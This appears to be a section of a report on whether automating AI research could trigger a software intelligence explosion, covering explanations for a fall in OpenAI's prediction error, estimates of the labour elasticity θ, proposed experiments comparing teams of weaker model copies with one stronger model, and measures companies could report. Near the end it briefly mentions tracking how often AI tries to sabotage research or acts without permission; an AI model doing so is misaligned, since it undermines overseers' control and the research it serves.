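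Part of the flat stretch could come from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the scores may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI divided text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and the later models would look worse than they are. That could make the earlier trend look too flat, but a change made in 2024 can't explain a bend in 2026. Ord raised the broader possibility that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

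If the bend is real, AI research labour is one possible cause, but the dates make it unlikely to have started the bend. According to OpenAI, its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, and agents' total running time was below human working time until June. A model released in February or March would have needed months of research and training beforehand. Even in March, agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own.

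The LessWrong user gw offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), attributing the acceleration to people's past work and to chips. According to gw, OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. Its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026, known as Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's account, OpenAI could then apply the improvements its researchers had saved up, and use compute it had previously been unable to use well, in several larger training runs that may have overlapped.

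Better data could also have contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of the public datasets and training recipes of 2019 to 2025. Better datasets reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. They used at most 10^19 operations, a millionth of a run of 10^25, so the balance may differ at OpenAI's scale. But if it is at all similar, a lot of training efficiency comes from work on data. Because the test text is OpenAI's own code, adding similar training data might also reduce this error more than it improved the model in general.

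These three explanations have different consequences for a software intelligence explosion. Larger training runs raise effective compute, but a company with a fixed number of chips can't keep making its runs larger. A backlog of human ideas can produce one burst of progress before it is used up. Of the three, only new ideas from AI researchers could sustain the feedback loop.

There is some evidence that AI contributed ideas later in the year. In OpenAI's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with an even lower error, which METR left out of its fitted trend. AI could have contributed substantially to the later part of the fall in error, even if people and compute started it, but testimony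 about one model doesn't show how large that contribution was.

METR's capability index and Epoch AI's show no break in trend to match the faster fall in error, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR researchers offer the hypothesis that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens as they work. A model that starts out better at prediction might then gain less from long reasoning than an older model did, which would partly offset its advantage. If the hypothesis is right, the research labour a company gets from a doubling of effective compute also depends on how long it lets each model think.

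## Experiments and disclosures that would test the assumption

The labour elasticity θ belongs to the part of the feedback loop that METR considers most uncertain, the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues make a rough attempt to quantify the loop and list the data that would improve their estimates.

### A rough calibration

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates if three quantities multiply to more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to training efficiency. They set the return to research at 1 because training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Progress then accelerates if each extra point brings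 at least 15% more research effort. That compounds to roughly a doubling over 4.5 points, so research effort has to double about as often as effective compute does.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its coding agent in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point. They consider fourfold an overestimate, so they conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

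This is a very rough test. The survey was about Mythos Preview, but the score is for Opus 4.8. The test also uses an average, which doesn't show recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the latest figure would be 19% a point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the response of research effort from budgets. Suppose AI labour equals the number of copies multiplied by capability to the power γ (gamma). Older studies of how developers can trade training compute for running compute imply a γ of 0.15 to 0.3. Multiplying this by 6.5, the paper's figure for how capability responds to effective compute, gives a θ of about 1 to 2. They don't do this multiplication, and the result deserves little weight, because the estimate of γ combines two studies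 that used different tasks and generations of models.

If a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share spent on running AI researchers shows how strongly total research effort depends on them. Multiplying that share by γ then gives how strongly research effort responds to capability. For progress to accelerate, the share would have to reach about half the budget if γ is 0.3, and all of it if γ is 0.15. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, although OpenAI said in July that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

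Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI. They also ask for the training compute of models since 2024, training efficiency measured at several scales, and the share of technical advances that AI produced. A randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity would give the most direct evidence about θ.

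### Experiments on compute and data

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from past records, but they think there is little more to learn from those records and more to learn from experiments. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare what they discover. Companies normally give more compute to projects they expect to succeed, so their records mix the effect of compute with the effect of a good idea. Random budgets would separate the two effects and show how well extra research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. Whitfill and Wu's estimates from company data gave opposite answers to that question.

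Such an experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Ho and Whitfill also propose scaling studies, which test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in larger ones. If small tests usually predict the results of large runs, a company with a fixed number of chips can try many more ideas. But checking this at the frontier requires a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

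Ho and Whitfill's remaining proposal is to change the training data and the algorithms separately, to find out how much software progress comes from data. Patel and Han did something similar in small experiments. If most of the progress came from better data, Ho and Whitfill say they might consider a software intelligence explosion less likely.

Ho and Whitfill's three experiments would improve estimates of r and of the compute bottleneck. They wouldn't show how many researchers a better model is worth, even though Ho and Whitfill ask whether being twice as smart is as good as having twice as many researchers.

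### A direct test of θ

A company could test the assumption by comparing two of its own models whose effective compute it knows. It would give one copy of the stronger model a research problem, then give the same problem to teams of one, two, four, eight or more copies of the weaker model, and repeat every run enough times to average out luck. Every run would have the same starting code, deadline and total compute for experiments, regardless of team size. If each copy brought its own compute, a large team might win because it ran more experiments.

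Let n be the number of weaker copies that do as well as one stronger copy, and let c be how many times more compute the stronger copy needs to run. Then

θ = log(n / c) / log(E₂ / E₁)

where E₁ and E₂ are the effective compute of the weaker and stronger models. Dividing by c is necessary because a company with fixed chips can run fewer copies of a more expensive model.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Model B has four times the effective compute of model A. In a week, one copy of B reduces the compute needed for a small training run by 6%. One copy of A reduces it by 2%, four copies by 4%, and eight copies by 6%, so n is 8. If both models cost the same to run, θ is log 8 / log 4, or 1.5. If B costs twice as much, θ is log 4 / log 4, or 1.

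Any single pair of models will give some value of θ, so testing the assumption requires at least one more model. Suppose model C has four times the effective compute of B, and all three cost the same to run. If θ stays at 1.5, eight copies of B should match one copy of C, and so should 64 copies of A, since each copy of B matches eight copies of A. The 64 copies could easily fail, because they might run out of different things to try or be unable to produce the ideas C did.

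The company should publish both n and the results for every team size. An exchange rate measured with eight copies may not hold for the millions of AI researchers in the models, especially if extra copies soon stop helping.

The problem should also meet most of the criteria that METR says made the NanoGPT speedrun suitable for its own study. It should resemble frontier research, progress on it should be regular and take few resources to check, and the models shouldn't have trained on it or seen later solutions. METR warns that the requirements that make a problem easy to study could also make AI look more useful than it is in real research.

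### Studies that come close

METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up NanoGPT training, starting from a record set in March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that remained when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. People became more cost-effective than GPT-5.5 at a budget of about $2,300 and than Opus 4.8 at about $3,300.

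The failures matter most for θ. If Opus 4.1 finds no improvement however large its budget, perhaps no number of copies would match one Opus 4.8. But METR used one long run per model instead of teams, and the models' effective compute isn't public. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the study also left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) compared single agents with teams. Six models each read seven new papers about language processing and proposed five small experiments for each paper. Each model worked once alone and once as a team of two proposers, a critic and a leader. Two other AI agents carried out all the experiments, so a model that was bad at coding could still get credit for a good idea.

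| | Sound, valuable and new proposals, out of 5 | Proposals that went beyond the paper and weren't obvious, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna alone | 0.7 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna team | 2.0 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol alone | 3.0 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 2.6 | 21 |

Luna is the smallest of these three OpenAI models. A team of Luna agents cost slightly less than a single one and closed much of the gap in sound proposals, but hardly any of the gap in original ones. If that pattern is real, the exchange rate for soundness is quite different from the one for originality. However, the study covers only seven papers, and Kanke found no clear overall advantage for teams. The study also doesn't show what 40 copies of Luna would do.

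The models' effective compute was unknown in both studies. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) used models with known training compute, but tested them on translation. Merali gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI, and found that a tenfold increase in training compute made them 12.3% faster. That gain is small, but it is for people using an AI assistant, not for AI working alone.

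*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later study of consulting, data analysis and management tasks, found that the AI models' own answers improved with training compute. But people who used the models produced answers of about the same quality whether they had a small early model or a frontier one. A test of θ should therefore have the AI systems work without human help, because that help may hide the differences between systems.

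### Results that would count for or against

The assumption would gain strong support if researchers measured θ on two generations of models and correctly predicted the exchange rate for the next. The rate would also have to hold on problems without quick feedback. For example, each team could choose among twenty research directions, and the company could then pursue all twenty for months to see which teams had chosen well. If the same θ worked there and on NanoGPT, modellers would have a good reason to use a single number.

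A falling rate would undercut the assumption that θ is constant. Suppose each generation has four times the effective compute of the last, and one copy of each new model is worth eight, then four, then two copies of the model before it. At equal running costs, θ falls from 1.5 to 1 to 0.5. With r at 1.4, θ × r falls from 2.1 to 0.7, so progress would accelerate at first and then slow down. A rising rate would also show that θ isn't constant, but models that assume it is would then underestimate the acceleration.

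If the rate varied widely between tasks, an average would be misleading. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that extra output on one task can't fully compensate for too little on another. A direct test should therefore report the tasks on which no number of weaker copies was enough, instead of leaving them out of the average. Those tasks could determine the pace of the whole research process.

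### General ability or training for research

A high exchange rate could mean that more effective compute makes a model better at thinking in general, or that its developers trained it specifically for AI research. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Scientist World*, give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. They turned 1,000 AI papers into research problems that an agent can work on, and scored each agent by how much it improved on the paper's method. Then they trained a small model to propose ideas, rewarding it according to the results of real experiments. Its score rose by 158%. On the median problem that it hadn't trained on, its ideas did as well as those of frontier models, although a frontier model had to carry them out.

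Two models with the same pretraining can therefore differ greatly in how good their research ideas are. If a company gives each new model more of this training, the models' research performance will rise along with effective compute even if effective compute contributes little to the improvement.

An experiment with four models could separate the two causes. A company would pretrain a small model and a large one, then make two versions of each, one with research training and one without. If the large model is worth about the same number of small ones with research training as without it, effective compute is improving research ability by itself. If the large model's advantage mostly disappears after both receive research training, that advantage was largely in skills a small model can also learn.

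The company could then test all four on research in an unfamiliar field, such as chemistry. Better results there from the research-trained models would suggest that the gain is general. If they improved only at AI research, they would have what Cunningham and colleagues call a narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms but does little for other work.

Narrow capability could still drive a software intelligence explosion, because the feedback loop only needs AI to be good at AI research. But progress would then depend on the supply of good research problems to train on, which effective compute doesn't measure. AI may be able to supply some of them, since Lu and colleagues used AI agents to build all 1,000 of their problems without human help. Those problems have quick, measurable results, however, and it would be much harder to build problems that train AI to choose a company's research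 direction.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen measures for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Five of them would help estimate θ.

| Measure | What it would add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | How research ability changes between models | Models soon reach the top scores |
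| Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | AI's ability compared with human labour | Expensive, and the people differ between trials |
| Yearly gains in compute efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Hard to separate better methods from larger training runs |
| Compute used for each activity | How much goes to running AI researchers and to experiments | Commercially sensitive |
| Compute as a share of research spending | How far companies are replacing labour with compute | Also rises when training runs get bigger |

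Staff surveys and the number of researchers a company employs would help a little, but surveys record opinions about productivity, and headcount could rise even as AI takes over more work, because people become more valuable as long as some tasks still need them. The other seven measures are mostly about oversight, such as how often AI tries to sabotage research and what it may do without permission. They matter for safety but wouldn't help estimate θ.

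None of the fourteen measures is θ itself. The trials come closest, and companies could make them much more useful by also testing an older model and reporting the difference in effective compute between the two models. Even so, Chan and colleagues warn that a single task only people can do might hold back research that is otherwise almost fully automated. Automating that task could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures.

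In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues say current reporting is incomplete and uneven, and suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending. Companies may resist, since many stopped publishing their training compute in 2024. But estimating θ requires only ratios: how many times more effective compute the new model has, how much more it costs to run, and how many copies of the old model match it. An auditor could check the underlying figures in private and publish θ without revealing how much compute the company has.
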